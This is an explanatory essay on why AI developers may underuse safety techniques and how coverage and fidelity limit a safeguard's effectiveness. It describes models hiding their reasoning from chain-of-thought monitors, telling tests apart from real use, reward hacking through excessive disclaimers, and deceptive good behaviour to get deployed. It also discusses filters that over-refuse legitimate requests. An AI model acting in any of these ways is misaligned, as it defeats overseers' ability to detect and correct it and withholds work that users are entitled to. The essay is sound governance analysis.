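# Why AI developers may neglect or misuse techniques for disciplining AI systems, and what that means for relying on them

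## What the techniques are and who decides whether to use them

Disciplinary techniques are the methods an AI developer uses to shape, watch or restrain the behaviour of its systems. They include training that rewards good conduct, monitors that follow what a system does, filters, isolated test environments, tests before release and the means to shut a system down. The company that holds a technique decides whether to use it and for what purpose. According to one argument in AI governance, a developer may leave off a technique that works, apply it to only part of a system's activity or use it for the company's own ends, because the developer spends the money and time while much of the benefit goes to other people.

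### How a developer trains a model

A general-purpose AI model is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of task, from summarising a document to writing computer code. It contains a network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. Training sets the weights by repeating the same process many times. The model produces an output, and an algorithm measures how far the output falls short of a target and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. Programmers don't write the resulting behaviour as rules, so a developer that wants a model to refuse some request has to train it further or put controls around it.

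The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes AI development as a series of stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but is not yet fit for any particular use.

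Post-training makes the model fit for use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, so that rewarded outputs become more common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on people's judgments. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they prefer, and that model's scores serve as the reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, and the result can serve as the reward.

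Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns reward, including behavior the developer never wanted, a problem known as reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which a Claude model in training repeatedly earned a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers to its answers. Anthropic discarded three days of training to return to a version without such habits.

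Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this written reasoning is called the model's chain of thought. Developers usually combine a model with an interface, filters and tools such as a web browser, and the whole is called an AI system. A system that can pursue a goal over many steps with little human help is an agent. Staff can quickly switch off safeguards in the software around the model, but only more training can remove those in its weights.

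### The main techniques and what each one needs

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, surveys five practices meant to stop people from using AI for weapons or cyberattacks: filtering the training data, post-training, monitoring, controlling who gets access, and evaluating models before release. Developers also need protection against misconduct by the model itself, which can begin before any customer has used it. Sandboxes and the power to stop a run mainly protect against this kind of misconduct.

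Behavioural training uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make a model refuse harmful requests, report honestly on its own actions and stay within its permissions. It requires computing power and people to label examples and check that the training tasks reward the right thing, and the people are often scarcer. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its reviewers could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of those in use as faulty. Training a model to refuse can also make it refuse too readily and turn away legitimate users.

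Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading a model's written reasoning, usually with a second model, for signs of deception, cheating or other misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found across 13 evaluations that, in almost every setting, monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. The method depends on the reasoning staying informative. If a developer penalises bad thoughts during training, the model may learn to hide them, so developers try not to train on the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) acknowledges that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed even then.

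Such monitoring uses a good deal of computing power. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own multistage system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, with wide variation between workloads. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or a piece of one) and pass suspect cases to larger models, which examine the model's reasoning and actions together. The system also needs people on call. A top-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

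Classifiers are models that sort text into permitted and prohibited. An input classifier checks the user's request and an output classifier checks the answer, and either can block the exchange. Anthropic ships its generally available models with classifiers that run in real time and block, for example, requests to write malicious software. Classifiers add some computation to every exchange, and they can wrongly block customers' legitimate requests. A security engineer testing a company's defences makes many of the same requests as an attacker, so a strict filter blocks both. Partly for this reason, Anthropic gives some early partners a version with weaker filters.

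A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which a model can run code without reaching other systems. In its guidance to outside testers, Anthropic asks for no internet access by default, only one outside connection, to the model itself, and a check of the configuration before every evaluation. This mostly takes engineering work and patience. When OpenAI tightened its research environments in the summer of 2026, it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August many workloads for its strongest model had yet to move to the new environments.

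Tests before release measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a weapon, and how it tends to behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of test questions, observation during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad conduct. Good tests require specialists, computing power and time just before a launch, when delay is most awkward for the business. Tests have also become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

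To stop a run, a large developer must be able to find the right job among the many it has running at once and halt it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, an account from November 2026, describes a central system that connects all the company's research workloads and cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the monitoring system sends the offending job's identifier to Control Room, which refuses the job's next request to run the model. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses every request until service returns. That is the safe way for it to fail, but it means that a fault in the safeguard can stop legitimate research. The technique also needs people with the authority to halt expensive work when the evidence is incomplete.

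AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the total performance, money, time and user appeal that a developer gives up by making a system safer. Economists would recognise all of these as costs of production.

### Who chooses the safeguards at each stage

When a large developer starts training a new model, the choice of safeguards lies almost entirely with the company. Research teams pick the tasks and rewards, and management decides which runs to monitor. Before August 2026, for example, OpenAI chose to concentrate its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model could use tools. It then decided to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as its model Sol.

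In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, observes that risks now emerge during development itself, but says it does not seek to mandate requirements.

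Evaluation comes next and overlaps with training. The developer's own staff run most tests, and outside organisations may run others under agreements with the developer. The developer often weakens safeguards on purpose for these tests. Evaluators would learn little about whether a model can break into computers if a classifier blocked every attempt, so Anthropic gives its cybersecurity evaluators models with reduced filters. Safety during the test then depends heavily on the sandbox and on whoever configured it, who may work for another organisation. Several incidents in 2026 began in such tests.

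The developer may then use the model inside the company, to write code or help with research, for months before releasing it or without ever releasing it. During this internal deployment, the developer is its own customer, so no outside buyer can ask about safeguards. Bengio and colleagues say the public and policymakers know especially little about internally deployed systems. Company rules can also cover these systems less fully. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 with Californian and European Union law in mind, applies its risk assessments to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but to internal ones only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

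Public release is the stage with the most formal procedure. Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published set of rules for which safeguards apply at which level of capability or risk. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that issued or updated one in 2025, and note that most of these frameworks are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must have safeguards in place during development as well. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leadership, which also runs the business, can approve or reject the recommendation,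 and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Developers usually also publish a system card with a major model, which describes the model and reports test results, including any faults. Disclosing a fault does not oblige the developer to fix it before release. When Anthropic explained its summer 2026 incidents, it pointed to two faults in its models that earlier system cards had described.

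Governments sometimes intervene before a model's release. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. The request concerned who could use the finished model and did not affect earlier choices about training and internal use.

The last party to make these decisions is the deployer, an organisation that builds on or runs a model made by someone else, such as a bank that puts a customer-service assistant on its website. If the bank uses the model through the developer's servers, the developer's classifiers can stay in place, and the bank decides what to add, which tools to connect and whether an employee checks the results. If the developer has released the weights for download, the bank runs the model on its own machines. The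 weights include the effects of behavioural training, at least until somebody retrains the model, but they don't include filters or monitoring, so the bank must supply its own or go without.

### What it means to rely on a technique

Relying on a technique means accepting a more capable system than one otherwise would, because one expects the technique to keep the system in check. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released them anyway, with additional safeguards. OpenAI's rule for models at the "High" threshold similarly makes safeguards a condition of release.

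Using a technique is different from relying on it. A developer may monitor a weak model that it would have been willing to run unmonitored, in which case it loses only a precaution if the monitor fails. But if the developer is running a dangerous model only because it has a monitor, that failure removes its justification for running the model. Developers depend more on a safeguard as the system becomes more capable, and OpenAI asks whether chain-of-thought monitoring could become a "load-bearing control layer" for future systems.

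Deployers that buy access to a model, governments that permit its release and members of the public whose hospital or bank runs on it also rely on the techniques, mostly without being able to see whether a given safeguard is running. They depend on the technique working and on the developer keeping it switched on across everything it is supposed to cover. Experiments such as OpenAI's 13 evaluations provide evidence about whether a technique works, but a monitor's success rate in an experiment doesn't show how many of a company's training runs the monitor reads.

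## The argument, premise by premise

The argument that developers may neglect or misuse working techniques has five numbered premises:

1. A disciplinary technique reduces harm where a developer applies it fully and correctly.
2. Applying it costs the developer money, time, performance or user appeal.
3. The developer bears that cost but gets only part of the benefit, because much of the harm would have fallen on other people.
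4. So developers will tend to apply the technique too little, apply it to only part of what their systems do, or use it for ends of their own.
5. Other people have good reason to rely on the technique only to the degree that the developer really applies it.

"Too little" means less than would be best for everyone the decision affects, including the developer. Suppose a monitor costs a developer $10 million a year and prevents $30 million of expected harm, of which $6 million would have fallen on the developer. The other $24 million is an externality, a harm or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others and so does not enter the firm's accounts. Even a developer that knows these figures and has no wish to harm anyone gains $4 million by leaving the monitor off if it considers only its own accounts, while everyone together loses $20 million.

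### What kind of evidence bears on each premise

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical. Experiments such as OpenAI's 13 evaluations of chain-of-thought monitoring test premise 1. Computing bills, delayed launches and customers lost to over-strict filters are evidence about premise 2. Testing premise 3 requires finding out who pays when a system does harm and whether customers reward a developer for preventing it.

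Premise 4 is inferred from premises 2 and 3, but it is also a prediction, so anyone with access to the records can check it. They can look for incidents in which a developer had a safeguard but had not switched it on, or compare what companies promised with what they did. Premise 5 is a principle about what justifies trust. No experiment could confirm it, though figures on coverage would show how much reliance it allows in a given case.

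Cost explains only two of the three outcomes in premise 4. A developer may apply a technique too little because it is expensive. It may also apply a technique only partially, since the computing bill for a monitor grows with the amount of activity it reads, and a company can save money by monitoring less. Cost does not explain why a developer would turn a technique to its own ends. Explaining that requires the further premise that the same training can make a model follow a safety rule or favour its maker's products, so developer misuse needs its own evidence.

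Much depends on premise 3, which is stronger for some harms and techniques than for others. Bengio and colleagues say in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Tsoy (2026) reaches a more mixed result in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, using a mathematical model of a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The provider may invest too little in safety because it isn't fully paid for the value its investment creates. Competition among the firms building the products generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

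Rare and extreme harms can exceed everything a company has to lose, and the damage beyond that point falls on others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that firms' survival motives probably add to the distortions of competition and push the care they take against such risks further below the efficient level.

Premise 3 hardly holds for some techniques. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine seven ways of training or designing AI systems to be safe and ask, among other things, whether developers would be unwilling to pay for them. They see no such problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it makes a model more helpful and stops it insulting customers, so companies want it whether or not they worry about catastrophes. If the argument is right, we should therefore expect developers to readily adopt techniques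 that improve the product and to be slower to adopt those that mainly protect third parties.

### Three arguments that are easy to confuse with this one

Some critics deny premise 1, arguing that the techniques do not work. Others suspect that developers don't know about good techniques, perhaps because the research is new or scattered. Still others worry that outsiders strip safeguards away, for instance by retraining a model whose weights they have downloaded. All three are reasons to rely less on the techniques, but they call for different remedies. Research can improve the techniques, publication can make developers aware of them, and tighter control of the weights can keep outsiders from removing safeguards. These remedies don't help much if a developer controls the system and knows about a working technique but doesn't use it.

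This distinction affects what an incident can show. If a monitor read a model's reasoning and missed the misconduct, the incident is evidence about efficacy, which is how much a technique reduces harm when a developer applies it fully and correctly. If no monitor was running, the incident provides considerable evidence about the developer but none about efficacy.

The arguments affect one another. A monitor that raises many false alarms takes more staff time, so its poor efficacy gives a developer another reason to neglect it. Better techniques don't remove the problem, however, because the more harm a monitor can prevent, the more protection a developer loses by not running it.

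### From efficacy to effectiveness

Medical researchers have long distinguished between how well a treatment works in a trial and how well it works among patients who forget their pills. *The Connection between the Averted Infections Ratio and the Rate Ratio*, a paper on HIV-prevention drugs, defines efficacy as the effect under idealised conditions and effectiveness as the effect in real life, with imperfect adherence. In its simple model, a person has enough of the drug in the body at each exposure to the virus with probability P. If so, the drug cuts the risk of infection by a fraction ψ; if not, it gives no protection. The average risk is then P(1 − ψ) + (1 − P), or 1 − Pψ, times what it would be without the drug. Effectiveness is therefore Pψ, the efficacy multiplied by the share of exposures at which enough of the drug is present.

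An AI safeguard can lose force in one more way, because a developer may run a weaker version than the one researchers tested. It might use a smaller monitoring model, for example, or have nobody on call at weekends. This gives a formula with three factors:

**effectiveness = efficacy × coverage × fidelity**

Coverage is the share of an AI system's activity to which the developer applies the technique. Fidelity is how closely the technique as applied matches the technique as tested. A fidelity of 0.9 means the technique keeps nine-tenths of its tested power.

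Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous acts in tests, and the developer runs it on 80% of activity at a fidelity of 0.9. It then catches about 65% of dangerous acts (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648). Although each factor is fairly high, the share of dangerous acts that gets through more than triples, from 10% to 35%.

Losses of this kind are common in public health. *Coverage and Awareness of and Compliance with Mass Drug Administration* describes a campaign against lymphatic filariasis, a parasitic disease, in the Burdwan district of West Bengal. Health workers got the drug to 48.76% of the population, but only 34.16% took it. Stopping transmission requires about 85%. Malaria researchers call this pattern "effectiveness decay", according to *Effective Coverage in Health Systems*.

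The 65% figure assumes that danger is spread evenly over the system's activity, and it may not be. Suppose the fifth of activity that the developer leaves uncovered holds 60% of the danger. The monitor then covers only the other 40%, and the share of danger it catches falls to about 32% (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9). A developer can also beat even coverage by monitoring the riskiest work first, as OpenAI said it tried to do before August 2026. If the uncovered fifth holds only 5% of the danger, the monitor catches about 77%.

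| Share of danger in the uncovered fifth | Calculation | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 | 77% | 23% |
| 20% (danger spread evenly) | 0.9 × 0.80 × 0.9 | 65% | 35% |
| 60% | 0.9 × 0.40 × 0.9 | 32% | 68% |

A developer that reports monitoring 80% of its activity has left out the more important number, the share of the danger that lies in the other 20%. That share is hard to know in advance, and it may grow, because a capable model that can tell where it isn't monitored might behave worse there.

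The sums rest on three other simplifying assumptions: fidelity is the same everywhere, no second safeguard catches what the monitor misses, and a dangerous act is stopped once the monitor catches it. Health researchers account for such steps more carefully. The *Equity-oriented toolkit for health technology assessment and knowledge translation* lists five elements that determine how well a treatment works in a community: efficacy, accurate diagnosis, compliance by health workers, adherence by patients, and coverage. The AI equivalent of compliance is an engineer reading the alert and halting the job. In the three-factor formula, any failure at that step has to be counted as part of fidelity.

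The chance of a disaster can be much higher when there are several developers. If each of five developers has a 5% chance of a disastrous lapse over some period, the chance that all five avoid one is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%. With 20 such developers, it would be about 64%. These figures apply only if the developers are equally careful and their lapses are independent. If they all face the same pressures, they will tend to lapse together. In the extreme case, either all five lapse or none does, and the chance of any disaster falls to 5%, but all five disasters would happen at once.

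### The decision to deploy

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a closely related decision in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which sets out a six-premise argument that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity by 2070. In one section, he asks why anyone would deploy a system that will later seek power in ways its makers did not intend. The answer isn't obvious because, as Carlsmith points out, if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people not to fly, rather than to die in crashes all the time.

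In Carlsmith's framework, the decision to deploy a system depends on what the decision-makers believe about it and on the harms and benefits they care about. They may want to deploy it for profit, power or prestige, because they hope to cure diseases, or because they fear a competitor will deploy first. They may be deterred by the prospect of an unreliable product, legal and reputational damage, danger to themselves, and concern for other people. A company may also expect to profit for some time from a system that will misbehave later, or expect to contain any misbehaviour.

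Carlsmith then singles out four risk factors, the first of which is externalities and competition. A choice can make sense for the person who makes it and still be very bad for society, as with carbon emissions. The comparison is imperfect because emitters suffer little from their own emissions, whereas a large enough AI disaster would also harm the people who caused it. But a single deployment may add very little to that risk, and many small risks can add up across companies and years. Competition can make this worse if each company accepts more risk because the others do.

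The number of developers matters because even if most are careful, some will be overconfident or will care more about profit. Carlsmith adds that companies that spend less on safety may be able to improve their systems faster, in which case the least cautious companies could end up with the most powerful systems.

Developers have a strong reason to fix a system that plainly ignores instructions, because nobody would buy it. The danger is in systems that perform well in tests and are hard to resist using. Carlsmith imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than humans, who can design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them. During a pandemic, even people who knew the risk would feel strong pressure to use them. The same pressure works against safeguards. The more useful a system is, the more is lost with each week that a safeguard delays it, and the system's good behaviour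 makes the safeguard look less necessary.

The last factor is deception. A capable system with aims of its own might behave well in tests to get deployed, and its developers would then decide whether to deploy it based on false beliefs. This factor mostly supports the argument that the techniques do not work, because a developer could spend heavily on testing and still be fooled. The neglect argument depends only on the other three factors, and it applies even to systems with no aims of their own.

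Later philosophical work has restated the six premises with labels. In the version that Thorstad uses in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the premise that it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents is followed by one called Incentives: "There will be strong incentives to do so." Incentives to build such systems aren't necessarily incentives to build them without safeguards, just as strong incentives to build airliners aren't incentives to skip inspections. The next premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy, is more relevant to whether developers will neglect safeguards. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside make the link to incentives explicit in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), where competitive pressure is one reason that imperfectly controlled agents may look attractive.

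Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of the six-premise argument have not shown that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. This objection leaves the neglect argument standing, because careless use of AI can do harm even if no system seeks power. Thorstad's 2024 paper challenges the neglect argument more directly by objecting that some of the threats in formal models have simple technical fixes and so may not last. But if premise 4 is right, a threat may last even when a fix exists, because somebody still has to pay for the fix and use it.

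### Why layers of protection can fail together

Developers usually combine several techniques so that one can catch what another misses. The psychologist James Reason compared this kind of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. In *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998), each slice is a layer of defence, and every slice has holes. Some holes come from mistakes and rule-breaking by the people operating the system and soon close. Others come from decisions by designers and managers and may go unnoticed for years. An accident happens only when the holes line up, which is why disasters in well-defended industries are rare.

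In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply the picture to humanity's survival. They describe four layers, any one of which is enough for humanity to survive if it holds. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If neither happens, powerful systems may have goals that don't lead them to destroy us (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would (oversight). They calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of holding, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. At 90% it is 0.01%, and at 10% it is about 66%.

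Multiplying the layers' chances of failure gives the right answer whether or not the layers are independent, as long as each figure is the chance that a layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. Suppose the first layer has a 50% chance of failing, and whatever broke it raises the chance of failure to 80% for each of the other three. The chance that all four fail is then about 26%, or about four times the earlier figure.

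The same holds for a developer's techniques. Dung and Mai give the two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail on the same occasions, the chance that all ten fail is still 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

Commercial pressure can make safeguards much more likely to be missing at the same time. Imagine three safeguards, each missing 10% of the time. If the gaps are independent, all three are missing together 0.1% of the time. Now suppose the company spends a tenth of the year rushing to launch a model, and each safeguard is missing 70% of the time during the rush and about 3% of the time otherwise. An auditor who looked at only one safeguard would still find it missing 10% of the time. But if the gaps are otherwise independent, all three would be missing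 together about 3.4% of the time, or 34 times as often as before. These figures are invented, but the safeguards don't need to share a technical weakness for this to happen. A monitor and a sandbox can work in entirely different ways and still need the same budget and the same engineers in the same week.

Reason reached a similar conclusion about industrial safety. The layers of a good defence are spread throughout an organisation, so only something equally widespread can weaken them all. Reason thought the organisation's culture could do this. Staff break safety rules most often where they sense that production and commercial goals matter more than safety. Worse, managers leave known gaps in these defences unfixed. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in Singapore. The bank's treasurer later admitted that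 balancing the books should have had the highest priority, "but there was always something else more pressing".

In the Bhopal disaster, several physical safeguards failed at once for reasons connected with money. In December 1984 more than 40 tons of poisonous methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a pesticide plant in India, and an estimated 3,800 people died immediately. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity and its managers had orders to prepare it for sale. Three weeks before the leak, staff had turned off the scrubber that neutralised escaping gas. They had also drained the coolant from the refrigeration unit for use elsewhere in the plant. The flare, meant to burn off gas, had been out of action for three months. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* adds that management had cut staffing, pay, training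 and the upkeep of safeguards at the loss-making plant. Multiplying the failure rates of the scrubber, refrigeration unit and flare as if they were independent would have given a badly misleading estimate of the risk.

Incentives also influence which layers a developer adopts. In Dung and Mai's comparison, the training methods that are cheap and easy to add to current models share almost all their weaknesses. For example, they all depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce. The two methods that avoid most of these weaknesses would greatly reduce performance or require a lot of human labour, and Dung and Mai expect private companies not to adopt them for fear of falling behind. The analysis is exploratory and covers only seven methods. If it is roughly right, though, a company that chooses safeguards because they are cheap and easy to add will tend to end up with several that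 fail under the same conditions.

Cappelen and colleagues also argue that even good oversight might not last, because developers can use the safety it gives them to build something more powerful. A perfectly controlled system could probably be made much more capable by giving up a little control, and a company would be tempted to make that trade again and again. Vredenburgh, in a reply to their paper, explains why nobody might notice when this becomes dangerous. Before the financial crisis, banks gradually reduced their cash reserves, and for years nothing went wrong because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Each reduction added very little risk, so a rule against serious risks would have allowed each one, even though it would have called for caution about all of them together. A developer that leaves a monitor off one more training run is in much the same position.

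### Does the argument prove too much?

Premises 1 to 3 don't seem to be enough to produce neglect, because they also hold for brakes, sprinklers and clinical trials, which work, cost money and protect people other than the firm that pays for them. Yet airlines generally don't skip maintenance, and drug companies generally don't skip trials. Carlsmith notes that drug companies compete hard and gain a lot from being first, but there is no race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces have raised the minimum standard.

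That is a good objection to the claim that developers will always neglect working safeguards, but a weaker one to the claim that they will underuse them unless they bear enough of the harm from neglect or receive enough of the benefit from safeguards. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drug makers have such incentives because regulators demand extensive testing before a drug goes on sale, doctors and patients strongly prefer drugs with a good record, and insurance adds a further incentive. For most uses of AI, the paper found that approval rules are minimal or absent, and that customers struggle to judge safety and may care more about features. Governments have since begun to intervene in some releases, as the United States did with a request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6, but that request left OpenAI to choose which safeguards to use in training.

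The argument's prediction has also come true in other industries. Union Carbide, the company behind the Bhopal plant, made the same pesticide in West Virginia, and Broughton reports that safety equipment and procedures there were far better. The company knew how to run the process more safely, so ignorance can't explain the difference. The Bhopal plant was losing money, and the local government knew of the safety problems but was reluctant to burden a large employer. Union Carbide also didn't bear the full cost of the harm. It settled for $470 million, and its shares rose 7% on the news. If the Bhopal victims had been compensated at the rate American courts were awarding to asbestos victims, the bill would have exceeded the $10 billion that the company was worth and insured for.

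The argument therefore applies to every industry, but how far its conclusion holds depends on how strong the opposing forces are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes this view of competition in AI. Liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome, so the effect of competition has to be established in each setting. In internal deployment, for example, there is no customer to check the evidence before the system is used, as a doctor does by reading trial results before prescribing a drug.

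## What safety techniques cost the developer

The cost in premise 2 is called the alignment tax. The EA Forum encyclopaedia entry *Alignment tax* defines it as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend, relative to an unaligned one. The size of the tax depends on which unaligned system is used for comparison, and the tax is negative if the aligned system is also the better product.

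The earliest work on the alignment tax that the EA Forum lists is a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky about the development time that alignment might add. In a 2020 talk, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping them agree to accept it together. The other is to reduce it, for example by making existing algorithms easier to align. Amanda Askell and colleagues discussed the tax in a 2021 paper on language assistants. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment work, divided it into performance, development and delay in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022).

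### Performance, computing, delay and users

A performance tax is a loss of ability at some task. If a model scores Z before alignment and something lower afterwards, Leike measures the loss by the extra computing the aligned model needs to get back to Z. Suppose it gets there by writing two answers each time and keeping the better one. It then uses twice the computing, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 1.3 times the computing, and the tax is 30%. (Leike's post gives 40% for this case, which counts all four answers as extra, although the model would have written one of them anyway.)

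Measuring the loss this way makes it possible to compare a safeguard that weakens a model with one that uses extra computing power, such as OpenAI's monitoring system, which has an overhead of roughly 20%. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who use a model through a developer's servers can easily switch to a competitor's. But much of OpenAI's monitoring covers training runs and evaluations, where customers aren't choosing between developers.

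The burden of a given percentage tax also depends on what it applies to. Leike imagines a developer that uses AI to do alignment research, at 1% of the cost of developing its next model. A 1,000% tax on that research would raise its cost to only 11% of the model's.

Development costs include researchers' time, computing and payments to people who judge the model's answers. Leike's rough guess was that OpenAI spent between 5% and 20% of GPT-3's development cost turning the model into InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. Most of that spending didn't depend on the model's size, so the same work would have been a smaller share of a larger model's budget.

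Delay costs a developer the revenue it could have earned by releasing the model sooner. OpenAI spent about nine months on alignment training for GPT-3. By 2022 it could do the same for a new model in about three months because it reused data and code. More recent delays have come from checking the training itself. In 2026, for example, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for a month.

Users may leave because a safeguard makes the product worse. When OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2, cautious filters made some legitimate uses harder. Two competitors with fewer restrictions, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more widely used. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. Users may also leave because they don't want what a safeguard does, even if it doesn't affect the product's quality.

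### A safety technique that paid for itself

Reinforcement learning from human feedback was a net benefit to developers. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Training on people's preferences teaches it to infer what the user wants and answer the question. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that researchers first developed the method as a safety technique, and that it also made systems more helpful.

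OpenAI asked people to compare answers to prompts that users had entered on its test site. On average, they clearly preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was also given a few worked examples. The smaller model is much cheaper to run, so OpenAI could offer a better product for less. InstructGPT's training did lower scores on some standard tests of translation and question answering, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data.

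However, these comparisons use a raw base model, which few customers would want. A developer today could train a model to be as helpful as possible without training it to refuse requests, and that model would be a much stronger competitor. Leike acknowledges that the preference figures leave out content restrictions, which may carry their own tax when a model refuses legitimate requests. The negative tax therefore comes from training for helpfulness, and other behaviours instilled with the same method may still carry a positive tax.

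Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". For example, human feedback was key to the early AI assistants, and advances in reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible. This pattern could arise because safety and usefulness naturally go together, which would be encouraging, or because companies mostly worked on the safety methods that helped their products, so other methods made less progress.

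### The watermark that OpenAI held back

A text watermark is a statistical pattern hidden in a model's writing through slight changes to its choice of words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a detector that knows it can recognise the text. On 4 August 2024 Deepa Seetharaman and Matt Barnum reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had such a tool for ChatGPT. According to Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, staff had debated the project for roughly two years and the tool had been ready for about one. A person familiar with it said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". Slashdot's *OpenAI Grapples With Unreleased AI Detection Tool Amid Cheating Concerns* gives the tool's reported success rate as 99.9% when ChatGPT had written a substantial amount of the text.

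OpenAI had commissioned surveys in April 2023, and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes the results in a blog post. People worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69% expected it to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. The *Journal*, as quoted by the news site OODA Loop, reported that employees wavered between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users.

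OpenAI gave other reasons. In an update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), published on the day of the *Journal*'s report, the company confirmed that the method was highly accurate and survived local changes such as paraphrasing. It was much less effective when someone rewrote a whole text by machine, so a determined cheat could easily avoid detection. OpenAI also worried that the tool would stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. And although false alarms were rare, widespread use would produce many of them. If a detector wrongly flagged one human essay in 10,000, for example, and schools ran it on 50 million human essays, it would flag 5,000 essays by innocent students.

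An OpenAI spokesperson called text watermarking "technically promising" but said it carried important risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT*. OpenAI's update did not mention lost users. It said the company had prioritized audio and visual content because people widely consider it riskier, and was still considering the text watermark alongside alternatives such as signed metadata, which produces no false positives.

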